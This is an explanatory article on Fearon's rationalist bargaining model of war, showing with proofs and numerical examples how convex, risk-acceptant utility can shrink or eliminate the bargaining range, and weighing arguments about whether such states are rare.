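# Risk-Acceptant States and the Bargaining Model of War

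## The bargaining model of war

The bargaining model of war is a theory in international relations that explains war as a failed negotiation. Two states dispute something of value, either could fight for it, and the model is meant to explain why they did not settle. Most scholars use the version by the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) proved that two states always have some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting if a few conditions hold, including that neither state likes to gamble with the thing in dispute.

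A state's motive for fighting is not enough to explain a war, because many states have motives and never fight. Lake and Wan (2025) recount in *Paradigm Shift* that once scholars counted every pair of states that could have fought, they found that war was rare, even between states with real conflicts of interest. On the older view, a state goes to war because it wants something and thinks victory is worth the losses, so a historian who finds the motive has explained the war. Lake and Wan regard the shift to the bargaining view as complete, and cite the widely used textbooks that now teach war as a failure of bargaining.

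### The puzzle

War kills people, costs money and often destroys the very thing in dispute. Whatever terms the two sides end up with, both would have been better off agreeing to them at the start instead of fighting. This is true even of a victor whose gains exceed its losses, since it would have had the same gains without the losses. Fearon calls this *ex post* inefficiency, meaning that the waste is clear after the war. But governments also know beforehand that war will be wasteful, so the question is what keeps them from reaching an agreement that avoids it.

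Fearon thinks wanted wars, which leaders chose as a worthwhile gamble, need explaining as well as unwanted wars, which leaders blundered into. Historians often find only the unwanted ones puzzling. A leader may prefer war to the status quo, but the status quo is only one of the peaceful outcomes available. An explanation of a wanted war must therefore show why no other peaceful outcome would do.

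Fearon calls an explanation that meets this requirement "rationalist." He sets aside, without denying their importance, the explanations that leaders are irrational and that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He considers instead "unitary" states, which act as single decision-makers and whose leaders weigh the costs and risks correctly but still fight. A rationalist explanation must show what stops two such states from finding, or agreeing on, a deal that both prefer to war.

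Several familiar accounts of war do not explain why states fight instead of reaching a bargain. One is anarchy, the absence of a world government to punish aggression. Anarchy allows states to use force, but it gives them no reason to choose force over a bargain that avoids the costs of war. Another account is that each side expects the benefits of war to outweigh its costs. This compares war only with the status quo, not with the deals the states could reach instead.

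### Fearon's model

Two states, A and B, dispute a stake that they can divide, such as territory. A's share is x, a number from 0 to 1, and B's share is 1 − x. Each state has a utility function, which gives a number for how much it values each possible share. A's is uA(x) and B's is uB(1 − x). Each state always prefers a larger share, and Fearon sets the utility of having nothing to 0 and of having everything to 1. This scaling does not affect the results, because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

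If the states fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The winner takes the whole stake, and both sides pay a cost, cA for A and cB for B, each greater than zero. War is therefore a costly lottery. A state's war value is its expected utility from entering that lottery, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, less the cost:

A's war value = p × uA(1) + (1 − p) × uA(0) − cA = p − cA

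B's war value = (1 − p) × uB(1) + p × uB(0) − cB = 1 − p − cB

The costs of war are in units of utility, relative to the value of the prize. A cost of 0.2 means that fighting lowers a state's utility by a fifth of the difference between having the whole prize and having none of it. Two states with little to win from each other therefore have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects many casualties.

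The war values also contain only the utilities of winning everything and losing everything, which the scaling fixes at 1 and 0. So a risk-averse state and a risk-acceptant one with the same p and costs have the same war value. They differ in how much they value the intermediate shares that a peaceful settlement can offer.

### The bargaining range

In the simplest case, each state's utility equals its share, so uA(x) = x and uB(1 − x) = 1 − x. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2023 lecture *Applications* gives each state a decision rule. B accepts a division if its share is worth at least its war value, 1 − x ≥ 1 − p − cB, or x ≤ p + cB. A accepts if x ≥ p − cA. Both accept any x between p − cA and p + cB, and this interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war that the two sides avoid, so the range exists whenever war has any cost.

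Suppose A would win with probability p = 0.7, and the costs of war are cA = 0.1 for A and cB = 0.15 for B. Then both prefer peace for any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.85 of the stake. If A grows stronger and p rises to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.95 but keeps its width. This is why Lake and Wan write that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. Where in the range the two sides settle depends on how they bargain. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's costs, it demands p + cB, which leaves B with exactly the value of fighting.

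Fearon illustrates the bargaining model with two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The value of war to each player is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20, or $30. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The two war values add up to $60, and the $40 difference between that and the original $100 gives the players room to make a deal.

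A side's minimum acceptable share is the smallest certain share that it values as much as fighting. Here it is $30 for each side, and a settlement is possible because the two minimums add up to less than $100. The same comparison works for sides with other attitudes to risk, although their minimums will differ.

### Risk attitude

The MIT lecture treats a probability p of winning everything as mathematically identical to a certain share p of the stake. This is true for the players above, but only because they do not care about risk.

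Risk attitude is a preference between a gamble and receiving the gamble's average result for certain. *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (O'Neill 1998) illustrates this with a choice between a sure $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. A person who is indifferent is risk-neutral, one who takes the sure $100 is risk-averse, and one who takes the gamble is risk-acceptant. In the bargaining model, the equivalent choice is between half the stake for certain and an even chance of getting all or none of it.

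With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 to everybody, so everything depends on what half the stake is worth. Lecture notes from Florida State University make utility a power of the share, which gives simple examples of each type:

| Utility of share x | Shape | Utility of a sure half | Utility of the gamble | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | concave (bulges upward) | 0.71 | 0.5 | risk-averse |
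| x | linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | risk-neutral |
| x² | convex (sags downward) | 0.25 | 0.5 | risk-acceptant |

When a state's utility curve is concave, each additional share of the stake adds less value than the one before, whereas on a convex curve it adds more. With the convex function x², where x is the share of the stake, the first half is worth 0.25 and the second half adds 0.75. A government might value a region this way if it gets little from partial control and a great deal from undisputed control.

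Fearon points out that risk aversion widens the bargaining range. Two risk-averse states would both prefer some deals to fighting even if war cost them nothing, because they would rather have a sure share than gamble. Risk acceptance, represented by convex utility, narrows the range and can eliminate it.

Taking a risk does not make a player risk-acceptant. In the $100 game, a risk-neutral player who is offered $20 will fight because the expected value of fighting is $30, and a risk-averse player may also fight if the offer is low enough. O'Neill complains that scholars of foreign policy often call a leader risk-acceptant just for choosing the uncertain course, when the choice shows only that this course had the higher expected utility for that leader.

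O'Neill's larger objection is that risk attitude depends on the scale used to measure the stake. Curvature compares equal steps along the stake, so it must be meaningful to call two steps equal. Dollars and square miles allow this, but most international disputes involve a bundle of territory, prestige, security and alliances, for which no such unit exists. Even where suitable units exist, different ones can imply different risk attitudes. O'Neill imagines someone investing for ten years whose utility is convex in the annual interest rate. The same person's utility for the final sum of money is concave (for rates above about 6 percent). Fearon concedes that risk attitude is relative to an underlying measure and uses territory as his example. That example is sound, but it leaves open what "risk-acceptant" means when the stake is influence or technological leadership. The choice of scale changes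 only the label, though, since a state accepts and rejects the same settlements whichever unit an analyst uses.

### The three assumptions

Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result and considers none of them especially strong. The first is that both states know there is one true probability p that A would win, even if they disagree about its value. The second is that both states are risk-averse or risk-neutral over the stake. Fearon likens a risk-acceptant leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed. The third is that the stake is divisible, so some feasible settlement falls inside the bargaining range.

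The first assumption ensures that a mutually preferable deal exists, but the two sides may not be able to see it. To do so, they need common beliefs, meaning the same estimate of who would win and knowledge of each other's costs and preferences. Suppose both players in the $100 game are certain of victory. Each then values war at $80, so their minimum demands add up to $160, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. A deal is still possible if they are less optimistic. If each player thinks its own chance of winning is 60 percent, each wants at least $40, which leaves $20 to spare. In general, the apparent bargaining range disappears when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + cA + cB.

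Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people with the same information must reach the same probabilities. On this strict definition, rational states can disagree only because of private information, something one side knows about its strength or resolve that the other does not. Analysts who study identical facts and still differ are boundedly rational, meaning they have a limited capacity to cope with a complicated world. Fearon finds bounded rationality entirely plausible as a cause of war but does not count it as a rationalist explanation.

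### Why rational states might still fight

Private information alone cannot explain war, because both sides would gain by sharing it. Fearon's first explanation therefore combines it with incentives to misrepresent. In the earlier $100 game, A might be unsure whether war would cost B $20 or only $5. A demand of $55 is safe, since even a B with low costs would accept the remaining $45. A demand of $70 succeeds only against a B with high costs, and otherwise leads to a war worth $30 to A. If A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B's costs are high, the larger demand is worth 0.75 × $70 + 0.25 × $30 = $60 on average. This is more than the safe $55, so even a sensible, well-run state would make the larger demand and accept a 25 percent chance of war.

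B could announce that its costs are low. But a B with high costs would gain $15 by making the same announcement, so A has no reason to believe it. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Berlin that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." To be believed, a state has to do something a less determined state would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, and such steps can themselves bring on a war.

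Secrets about military strength can lead to war in a similar way. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but the Russians would not have believed its claims about the quality of its army, and revealing the plan would have spoiled it. Fearon argues that if private information about strength often mattered, the archives should show leaders reasoning that an opponent's refusal to back down meant their own side was more likely to lose than they had thought, but he knew of no clear example.

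The second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because at least one of them would later have reason to break it. This can happen even when both sides are fully informed. Fearon describes three situations that create the problem, and the simplest is a large advantage to striking first. If the attacker in the $100 game wins 75 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $55 to either player, and no split gives both that much. Both would still prefer an even split to an ordinary war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that such advantages have often been big enough to cause a war by themselves, and suspects that they mostly narrow the bargaining range and make other problems worse.

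A shift in power can have the same effect. The MIT lecture gives an example with two rounds of bargaining, in which the winner of a war keeps the stake in both. Each round is worth $100, war costs $20, and B's chance of winning is 70 percent now but will fall to 30 percent. Fighting now is worth $70 + $70 − $20 = $120 to B. If B waits, it can get at most $110, which is the entire $100 now and then $10, the least that A will need to offer once A is strong. A would promise better terms for the second round, but nothing would hold it to the promise, so B attacks now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies this reasoning to artificial intelligence. The first country to build a superintelligent system might gain so large a lead that no one could enforce its earlier treaties.

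Fearon's third situation arises when the stake is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the new position to press for more. Both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

Fearon finds indivisibility, the remaining explanation, the least convincing. Some stakes seem to allow only a few outcomes, with none in between. If the $100 were a single banknote that could not be changed, the player left without it would prefer a war worth $30. Yet states can usually add money or concessions on other matters, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also take turns or draw lots. Tossing a coin for the banknote is worth $50 to each player, against $30 for fighting over it, and Fearon cites evidence that Mafia families have allocated construction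 contracts by lottery to avoid wars with each other. The two candidates for the Spanish throne, whose rivalry set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, could in principle have reigned in alternate years, though no one seems to have suggested it. Fearon argues that such an arrangement would have broken too many conventions to survive at home, so the obstacle lay in domestic politics rather than in the crown itself.

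## How convex utility removes the bargaining range

Fearon's result guarantees a peaceful settlement only if neither state is risk-acceptant. In his proof, in the appendix to *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the states' attitudes to risk matter in only one step, and that step fails if utility is convex. Whether a settlement still exists then depends on how convex the utility is and how much war costs.

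### Fearon's proof

The claim is that if both sides' utility functions are increasing and "weakly" concave (concave or straight), and war costs each side something, then there is an interval of divisions that both prefer to war. The proof gives each side a share close to its chance of winning and checks that neither would rather fight:

1. Pick a margin ε that is greater than zero and smaller than both cA and cB.
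2. Take any division x within ε of p, ignoring any that would fall below 0 or above 1.
3. Because A's utility is concave, uA(x) ≥ x.
4. Because x is at most ε below p, and ε is smaller than cA, x > p − cA.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give uA(x) > p − cA. The right-hand side is A's war value, so A prefers x to war.
6. By the same reasoning, uB(1 − x) ≥ 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, so B also prefers x to war.

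In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.7, and the costs of war are 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B. A margin of 0.09 is smaller than both costs, so both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.61 and 0.79 of the stake to war. This is only part of the full range for risk-neutral states, which runs from 0.6 to 0.85, but it is enough to prove that a range exists.

Step 3 is the only one that depends on what the states want, because the others compare probabilities, shares and costs. Concavity implies step 3 because a state with concave utility does not like gambling. A gamble that wins the whole stake with probability x yields x on average, and its utility on the 0-to-1 scale is also x. Such a state values a sure share x at least as much as this gamble, so uA(x) ≥ x. On a graph, a concave curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1 never drops below the straight line between those two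 points.

A convex curve with the same endpoints never rises above that line. If the curve is strictly convex, uA(x) < x for every share between nothing and everything. A state with utility x² values a 70 percent share at only 0.49, although a 70 percent chance of the whole is worth 0.7 to it. Step 4 still holds, but x > p − cA no longer implies uA(x) > p − cA, because uA(x) is now smaller than x.

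A bargaining range can still exist when the proof fails. Suppose that in the example above A has utility x² and B is still risk-neutral. A now rejects the 0.7 share that the proof starts from, because that share is worth 0.49 to A and war is worth 0.6. But B would accept as little as 0.15 of the stake, and the remaining 0.85 is worth 0.72 to A, so the two sides can still settle if A gets a larger share.

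### The minimum-share test

A general test for whether a settlement exists uses each side's minimum acceptable share, the share whose utility equals its war value. This minimum is p − cA for a risk-neutral A and the square root of p − cA for an A with utility x². If a side's war value is zero or less, its minimum is zero, since it would accept a share of zero rather than fight.

Call the two minimums mA and mB. A accepts any division in which x is at least mA, and B accepts any in which 1 − x is at least mB. Both therefore accept every x from mA to 1 − mB. Such an x exists exactly when

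mA + mB ≤ 1

If the smallest shares the two sides would accept instead of war add up to exactly 1, the whole stake, only one division is acceptable to both, and each side values it the same as war. If those shares add up to more than 1, no division is acceptable to both.

*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) applies the same arithmetic to settlements that must satisfy citizens as well as leaders. When both states are as strong as they can be, their requirements add up to more than 1, so no peaceful settlement can satisfy everyone. Slightly weaker states also fail to settle, because a small change in strength changes the requirements only slightly. Similarly, if convex utility makes the minimum shares add up to 1.1, a small change in the odds or the costs of war will not bring the total back to 1.

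The test also gives a shorter derivation of Fearon's result. If both states are risk-neutral or risk-averse, A's minimum share is at most p − cA and B's is at most 1 − p − cB, so the total is ordinarily at most 1 − cA − cB. (Either minimum could be zero if that state's war value is negative, but the total is still below 1.) Concavity is therefore sufficient for a bargaining range but not necessary, because the minimum share of a state with convex utility can rise somewhat before the total reaches 1.

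### War without costs

*Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas 2006) shows that two strictly risk-averse states can settle even if war is costless, for example by dividing the stake in proportion to their chances of winning. Two states with strictly convex utility cannot settle if war is costless. If each side gets part of the stake, uA(x) is less than x and uB(1 − x) is less than 1 − x, so the two utilities add up to less than 1. The values of war, p and 1 − p, add up to 1, so at least one side does worse under the settlement than in war. If one side gets everything, the other gets nothing and would rather fight. The bargaining range is therefore empty, however slight the convexity.

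The same result holds when one state has strictly convex utility and the other is risk-neutral. A bargaining range can survive, however, if the other state is risk-averse. Suppose that war is costless, each state has an even chance of winning, and A has utility x² while B has utility √x. A needs at least 0.71 of the stake to forgo war, but B would accept as little as 0.25. Both would therefore accept any division that gives A between 0.71 and 0.75.

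The same result can be shown on a graph of A's utility against B's. The utility frontier is the curve showing the most utility one side can get from a peaceful division for each level the other gets. For two risk-neutral states, it is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Costless war lies on that line at (p, 1 − p), and costs move it down and to the left, so that some settlement is better for both sides. With convex utility, the frontier bends towards the origin. For two states with utility x², an even split is at (0.25, 0.25), well below the straight line. At least one side prefers war to any given division until the costs of war move its payoffs below the curved frontier. Skaperdas points out that war is unavoidable when the payoffs from fighting lie outside the frontier.

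The parties could settle peacefully by drawing lots instead of dividing what is in dispute. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) treats a non-convex set of outcomes like this one as a case in which the parties cannot randomise, since drawing lots would make the set convex. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell uses the possibility of such lotteries to argue that risk acceptance never removes every deal that both sides prefer to war.

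### The $100 example again

In the earlier $100 game, with even odds, each player would accept no less than $30. Now suppose that each player's utility is the square of its share, and that war lowers each player's utility by 0.2, the value of $20 to a risk-neutral player. The value of war is still 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, but $30 now has a utility of only 0.3² = 0.09. A utility of 0.3 requires a share of √0.3, or about 0.5477, so neither player will accept less than $54.77.

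Together they need $109.54 to settle, but there is only $100 to divide. An even split is worth 0.25 to each, less than the 0.30 each expects from war, so both would rather fight. An uneven split helps one player and hurts the other. Giving A the $54.77 it needs to settle leaves B with $45.23, which is worth only 0.20 to B.

Convex utility raises each player's minimum by $24.77, or $49.54 in total, which is more than the $40 they previously had to bargain over. The rest of the game is the same. Both players still know that the odds are even, know each other's costs and preferences, and can divide the money to the cent. War still costs each of them 0.2. If only A had convex utility, the minimums would be $54.77 and $30, and the players would still have $15.23 to bargain over.

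An outsider could mistake these players for optimists. A risk-neutral player who thought its chance of winning was 75 percent would also want about $55, since 0.75 × $100 − $20 = $55. In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, the economist David Dickinson points out that when failed bargaining leads to an uncertain outcome, as in a lawsuit or a strike, the least that a risk-loving but unbiased bargainer will accept is indistinguishable from what a risk-neutral optimist will accept. Dickinson therefore measured beliefs and risk preferences separately in a laboratory experiment. Researchers have no such measurements for governments that refuse to settle, so a hard bargaining position alone is poor evidence of risk acceptance.

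### How convex utility has to be

With a utility function of the form x^r, we can calculate how much convexity is needed to remove the bargaining range. The further r rises above 1, the more risk-acceptant the state is.

Take two identical states with even odds and the same cost c. Because their minimum shares are equal, the shares add up to no more than 1 only if each is no more than a half. A settlement therefore exists exactly when a sure half of the stake is worth at least as much as war:

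0.5^r ≥ 0.5 − c

If c is 0.1, war is worth 0.4, and half the stake is worth less than war once r exceeds about 1.32. If c is 0.2, the threshold rises to about 1.74. When only A is convex and B is risk-neutral, B's minimum is 0.5 − c, so A can get at most 0.5 + c. The range vanishes when (0.5 + c)^r is less than 0.5 − c. The table gives the value of r above which no settlement exists at even odds.

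| Cost of war to each side | Value of war to each side | Threshold if both are convex | Threshold if one is convex and the other linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 3.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 7.21 |

A state with r = 1.32 would give up a sure half of the stake for anything better than a 40 percent chance of the whole. At a cost of 0.2 to each side, a single convex state facing a risk-neutral one would need r above 3.38 to rule out a settlement, and it would then prefer a 10 percent chance of everything to a sure half. So fairly mild convexity on both sides rules out a settlement if the costs of war are low, but it takes an extreme preference if the costs are high and only one side is risk-acceptant.

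The bargaining range also depends on each side's chance of winning. Two states with utility x² and costs of 0.2 have no bargaining range if A's chance is between about 28 and 72 percent. If A's chance is 75 percent, A needs 0.74 of the stake and B needs 0.22, so they can settle. The outcome of a lopsided war is more predictable, so the gamble appeals less to a risk-acceptant state. Convex utility is therefore most likely to remove the bargaining range when the states are about equally strong.

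The Florida State University notes, Mesterton-Gibbons's *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, work through a case with slightly uneven odds. Nation 1 wins with probability 0.4, war costs each nation 0.2, and both have the same r. The war values are 0.2 for Nation 1 and 0.4 for Nation 2. Applying the inverse of each utility function to these values gives the ends of the bargaining range:

| r | Least that Nation 1 accepts | Most that Nation 2 lets Nation 1 have | Width of range |
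|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | none |

When both nations are mildly risk-acceptant, at r = 1.5, the bargaining range still exists but covers only 12 percent of the stake, compared with 40 percent for two risk-neutral nations. The range closes at about r = 1.77, slightly above the 1.74 at which it closes when the odds are even, so none remains at r = 2.

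### When war destroys part of the prize

With convex utility, it is not obvious how much land or money a cost of 0.2 represents. Powell uses a more concrete cost, in which fighting destroys a fraction d of the disputed territory. A then has a probability p of winning the remaining 1 − d. If A is risk-neutral, its minimum acceptable share is p(1 − d), and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so the bargaining range has width d, the fraction that war would destroy.

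With utility x² and even odds, war is worth 0.5 × (1 − d)² to each side, where d is the share of the territory that war destroys. Each side's minimum acceptable share is the square root of this, or about 0.71 × (1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the territory, each side needs at least 64 percent of what exists now. The two minimums add up to 127 percent, so no split satisfies both sides, even though peace would save a tenth of the territory. Two states with these preferences can agree on a split only if they expect war to destroy at least about 29 percent of the territory, which is the point where each side's minimum falls to a half.

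Destruction disproportionately reduces the value of winning for a convex state, because the state values the last part of the stake most. When war destroys 29 percent of the stake, the winner keeps 71 percent, which is worth only half as much as the whole to a state with utility x². The threshold rises with the curvature of the utility function, from 21 percent for r = 1.5 to 37 percent for r = 3, but it never reaches 50 percent. If war destroys at least half of the stake, no state that prefers more to less would fight rather than accept an even split, whatever its attitude to risk. An even split of the intact stake would give each side at least as much as the winner would keep.

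In these calculations, the winner bears the damage and the loser gets nothing in either case. Real wars also cost the loser, in lives if not in territory, and this makes settlement easier. Skaperdas includes a version in which only the loser pays an additional cost. A state weights this cost by its chance of losing, so at even odds a loser's cost of 0.5 lowers the war value as much as a certain cost of 0.25. That is just enough to make two states with utility x² willing to split the stake evenly.

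### Convexity over part of the stake

The utility functions do not have to be convex throughout, as they have been so far. The test depends on only one point on each side's curve, the share at which its utility equals its war value.

Whether two identical states with even odds of winning can settle depends only on whether each values a sure half of the territory at least as much as war. Suppose a government's utility runs from 0 for none of a region to 1 for all of it. Half the region is worth only 0.2, but utility rises steeply to 0.9 at 70 percent and then levels off. Between a half and the whole, this government is risk-averse, so it would take a sure 70 percent over an even chance of 50 or 90 percent. But if war costs 0.2, fighting is worth 0.3, which is more than the value of half the region. The government needs about 53 percent to settle, and so does a rival with the same preferences.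 No division gives both that much, so they fight even though both are risk-averse over the upper half of the range.

Convex utility can remove the bargaining range because war is a gamble between everything and nothing. The effect depends on whether the utility curve is below the straight line from 0 to 1 at the relevant share, and by how much. A curve can be below that line even where it is concave, and it can be above the line despite being convex elsewhere. Suppose a government attaches little value to the first tenth of a region, but its utility then rises quickly, so that half is worth 0.6. Its utility is convex at the bottom, but it prefers a sure half to an even chance of all or nothing. Two such governments with even odds of winning could settle even if war had no costs.

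Fearon loosely states his assumption as a preference for a fifty-fifty split over a fifty-fifty chance at all or nothing. For identical states with even odds, his result requires only this preference. Concavity extends it to all other divisions and odds. A state without the fifty-fifty preference does not necessarily like gambling in general.

In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) object that Fearon's doubts concern leaders who are risk-acceptant over the entire range of outcomes. They think leaders who are risk-acceptant over only some outcomes are less unusual. In their model, leaders need to keep support at home, which makes their utility S-shaped, convex for bad outcomes and concave for good ones. An S-shaped curve does not always remove the bargaining range. If both sides' utility rises steeply around an even split, that split gives each of them about as much utility as an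 even chance of winning. The range is more likely to disappear when both sides need well over half to reach the upper part of the curve, because no division can put both of them there.

A convex utility curve need not reflect a psychological taste for risk. Skaperdas shows that a side which uses land to produce goods, with each extra acre adding less output than the last, will prefer a sure share of the land to a fight for all of it, even if it does not dislike risk. If each extra acre instead adds more output than the last, a government that only wants to maximise its average output will act like a risk-acceptant state.

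### Risk attitude when the range survives

When both sides know everything relevant, they can settle if the minimum shares they would accept add up to no more than 1. Risk acceptance causes war only when it pushes the total above 1. Tarar (2022), in *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war*, shows that under uncertainty, even a small increase in either side's willingness to take risks makes war more likely, whether or not that side is risk-acceptant overall, and even if a bargaining range remains. This is because a state that does not know what its opponent will accept takes a gamble when it makes an offer, in addition to the gamble of war itself.

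Mesterton-Gibbons's lecture has a simple model of such an offer. Nation 1 annexes territory up to some share x, and Nation 2 either accepts or goes to war. Nation 1 knows the odds but not Nation 2's cost of war, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If Nation 1 is risk-neutral, wins with probability 0.4 and has a cost of 0.2, its best choice is to take 0.8 of the stake. Nation 2 fights if its cost is below 0.4, so the chance of war is 40 percent.

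The lecture stops at the risk-neutral case, but the calculation is easy to repeat with Nation 1's utility set to x to the power r and Nation 2 left as it was:

| r for Nation 1 | Share Nation 1 takes | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 43% |
| 1.2 | 0.86 | 46% |

A bargaining range exists in every row. Even at r = 1.2, Nation 1 would settle for about 0.26 of the stake, and a Nation 2 with no costs would settle for 0.6. Nation 1 could avoid war entirely by asking for only 0.4, but it prefers to ask for more and risk a refusal. Its demand grows as it becomes more risk-acceptant.

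## The case for leaving risk-acceptant states out of the theory

Risk-acceptant states may have no settlement they would all accept, even if they agree on the odds of winning and know each other's costs. Gottfried and Trager (2016) point out in *A Preference for War* that most formal models of conflict nevertheless leave such states out. Two arguments support the omission. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences. O'Neill's work on measurement suggests, more radically, that "risk-acceptant" may have no definite meaning when the stake is territory or influence.

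### The compulsive gambler

Fearon presumes that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. They can lose both in a war, so he finds it plausible that they dislike gambling on one. A risk-acceptant leader, like a compulsive gambler, would accept a series of gambles even though its expected result is the end of the state and the regime. Hitler is the only leader he names as possibly risk-acceptant.

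A numerical example shows why the comparison is persuasive. Suppose a state fights a rival of its own size at even odds, and the winner takes all of the loser's territory. After each win, the state fights another rival of its new size on the same terms. Its utility is the square of its size, where its original size is 1.

| Wars fought | Chance that the state survives | Size if it survives | Average size | Expected utility |
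|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Each war halves the state's chance of survival and doubles its expected utility. The state would therefore choose three wars over none, despite a seven-in-eight chance of extinction. If it began with an eighth of the world's territory, it would end up with all of it or nothing. Costs do not necessarily deter such a state. If each war destroys a tenth of the two sides' territory, the state's average size after three wars falls to 0.73 of what it was, but its expected utility still rises to about 4.25 times its starting value. I can think of few governments that would make this choice.

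The comparison works only if the leader is risk-acceptant at every size and keeps gambling. Goemans and Fey's leaders are risk-acceptant over only some outcomes, and would stop when they reached the outcome they wanted. For example, a government that cares intensely about recovering one lost province, and little about gaining more, might fight for the province at even odds and never fight again.

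Most wars also put much less than the whole state at stake. Suppose a state has utility x² over all its territory, where x is now the number of provinces it holds. It has nine provinces and disputes a tenth with a neighbour in the same position. The curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch, so half of the disputed province is worth 0.487 of the whole province to each state, equivalent to an r of only about 1.04 in the x^r form. Even if war costs each side as little as 0.05, they can settle unless r exceeds about 1.15. A leader can therefore be risk-acceptant over the whole range from no territory to the entire world and still settle ordinary border disputes. This supports Fearon's practical conclusion, because the preferences he describes would seldom cause a limited war. It also means such a leader would find few gambles worth taking, and so might not ruin the state after all.

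A risk-acceptant leader can be rational, because expected utility theory requires consistent preferences but does not restrict attitudes toward risk. O'Neill observes that one can call Khrushchev risk-acceptant and Brezhnev risk-averse without implying that either was less rational. Fearon concedes that the compulsive gambler is rational, and his argument does not depend on denying it. He was looking for explanations of war that are both theoretically coherent and empirically plausible, and he doubts only the plausibility of explanations based on risk acceptance. If he is wrong about that, a rationalist explanation of war does not strictly need private information, commitment problems or indivisible issues, as Gottfried and Trager note.

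Even if risk-acceptant leaders are rare, they could cause a good share of wars. Suppose, for illustration, that one leader in fifty is risk-acceptant, and that these leaders fight over one dispute in ten while others fight over one in a hundred. About 17 percent of wars would then involve a risk-acceptant leader. Hitler, the one leader Fearon names as possibly risk-acceptant, started the European part of the deadliest war in history.

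### Whether reckless states disappear

The gambler comparison suggests a further argument that Fearon does not make. If risk-acceptant states tend to destroy themselves, the states that survive should mostly be cautious. Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist theorist of international relations, similarly argued that competition punishes states that neglect their security, much as a market punishes firms that neglect profit.

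Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, objects that few states die, especially since the Second World War, and that states with foreign policies as different as those of Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive. Surviving as a great power is much harder, and Rendall argues that competition for that rank often favours risky and aggressive states. Sweden dropped out of the competition after the seventeenth century and had three centuries of relative calm, while Prussia stayed in and its path led to great influence, two German bids for control of Europe, and partition. The German general Helmuth von Moltke, who evidently did not put security first, complained during the Moroccan crisis of 1911 that unless Germany took a firmer stand, it would "make money without interference and develop into ninnies." Rendall compares the great powers to gamblers at Monte Carlo,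 where most people lose money but anyone at the top tables must have been willing to bet heavily.

The doubling arithmetic is consistent with both Fearon's doubt and Rendall's reply. Suppose there are 64 cautious states that never fight and 64 risk-acceptant states that fight each other in pairs, all of the same size. After three rounds, only eight of the fighters are left. They make up 11 percent of the surviving states, but each is eight times its original size, and together they hold half of all territory. (If each war destroys a tenth of the territory involved, they hold 42 percent.) Risk acceptance would then be rare among the surviving states as a whole, even though all the largest ones were risk-acceptant.

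Rendall does not show that real great powers were risk-acceptant in the technical sense. The article classes Napoleonic France, Hitler's Germany and Putin's Russia as risk-acceptant, but it argues that great powers behave as if they wanted to maximise their influence. A state that maximises its average influence is risk-neutral over influence, just as a firm that maximises its average profit is risk-neutral over money. Both will take large risks if the average return is high enough.

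Rendall also gives a reason to expect caution in democracies. Most people value what they have over what they might gain, so voters tend to reward leaders who put security first. The article compares authoritarian great powers with firms owned by investors, who may accept some risk of bankruptcy for higher expected returns. Democracies resemble firms owned by their workers, who could lose their jobs and savings. Fearon's picture of leaders who want to keep what they have is therefore more convincing for democracies than for authoritarian great powers.

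### The missing unit

O'Neill's objection would apply even if Fearon were right about leaders. Calling a state risk-averse or risk-acceptant requires a scale with equal steps. IQ, for example, is not such a scale, because it is unclear in what sense a step from 60 to 70 equals a step from 130 to 140.

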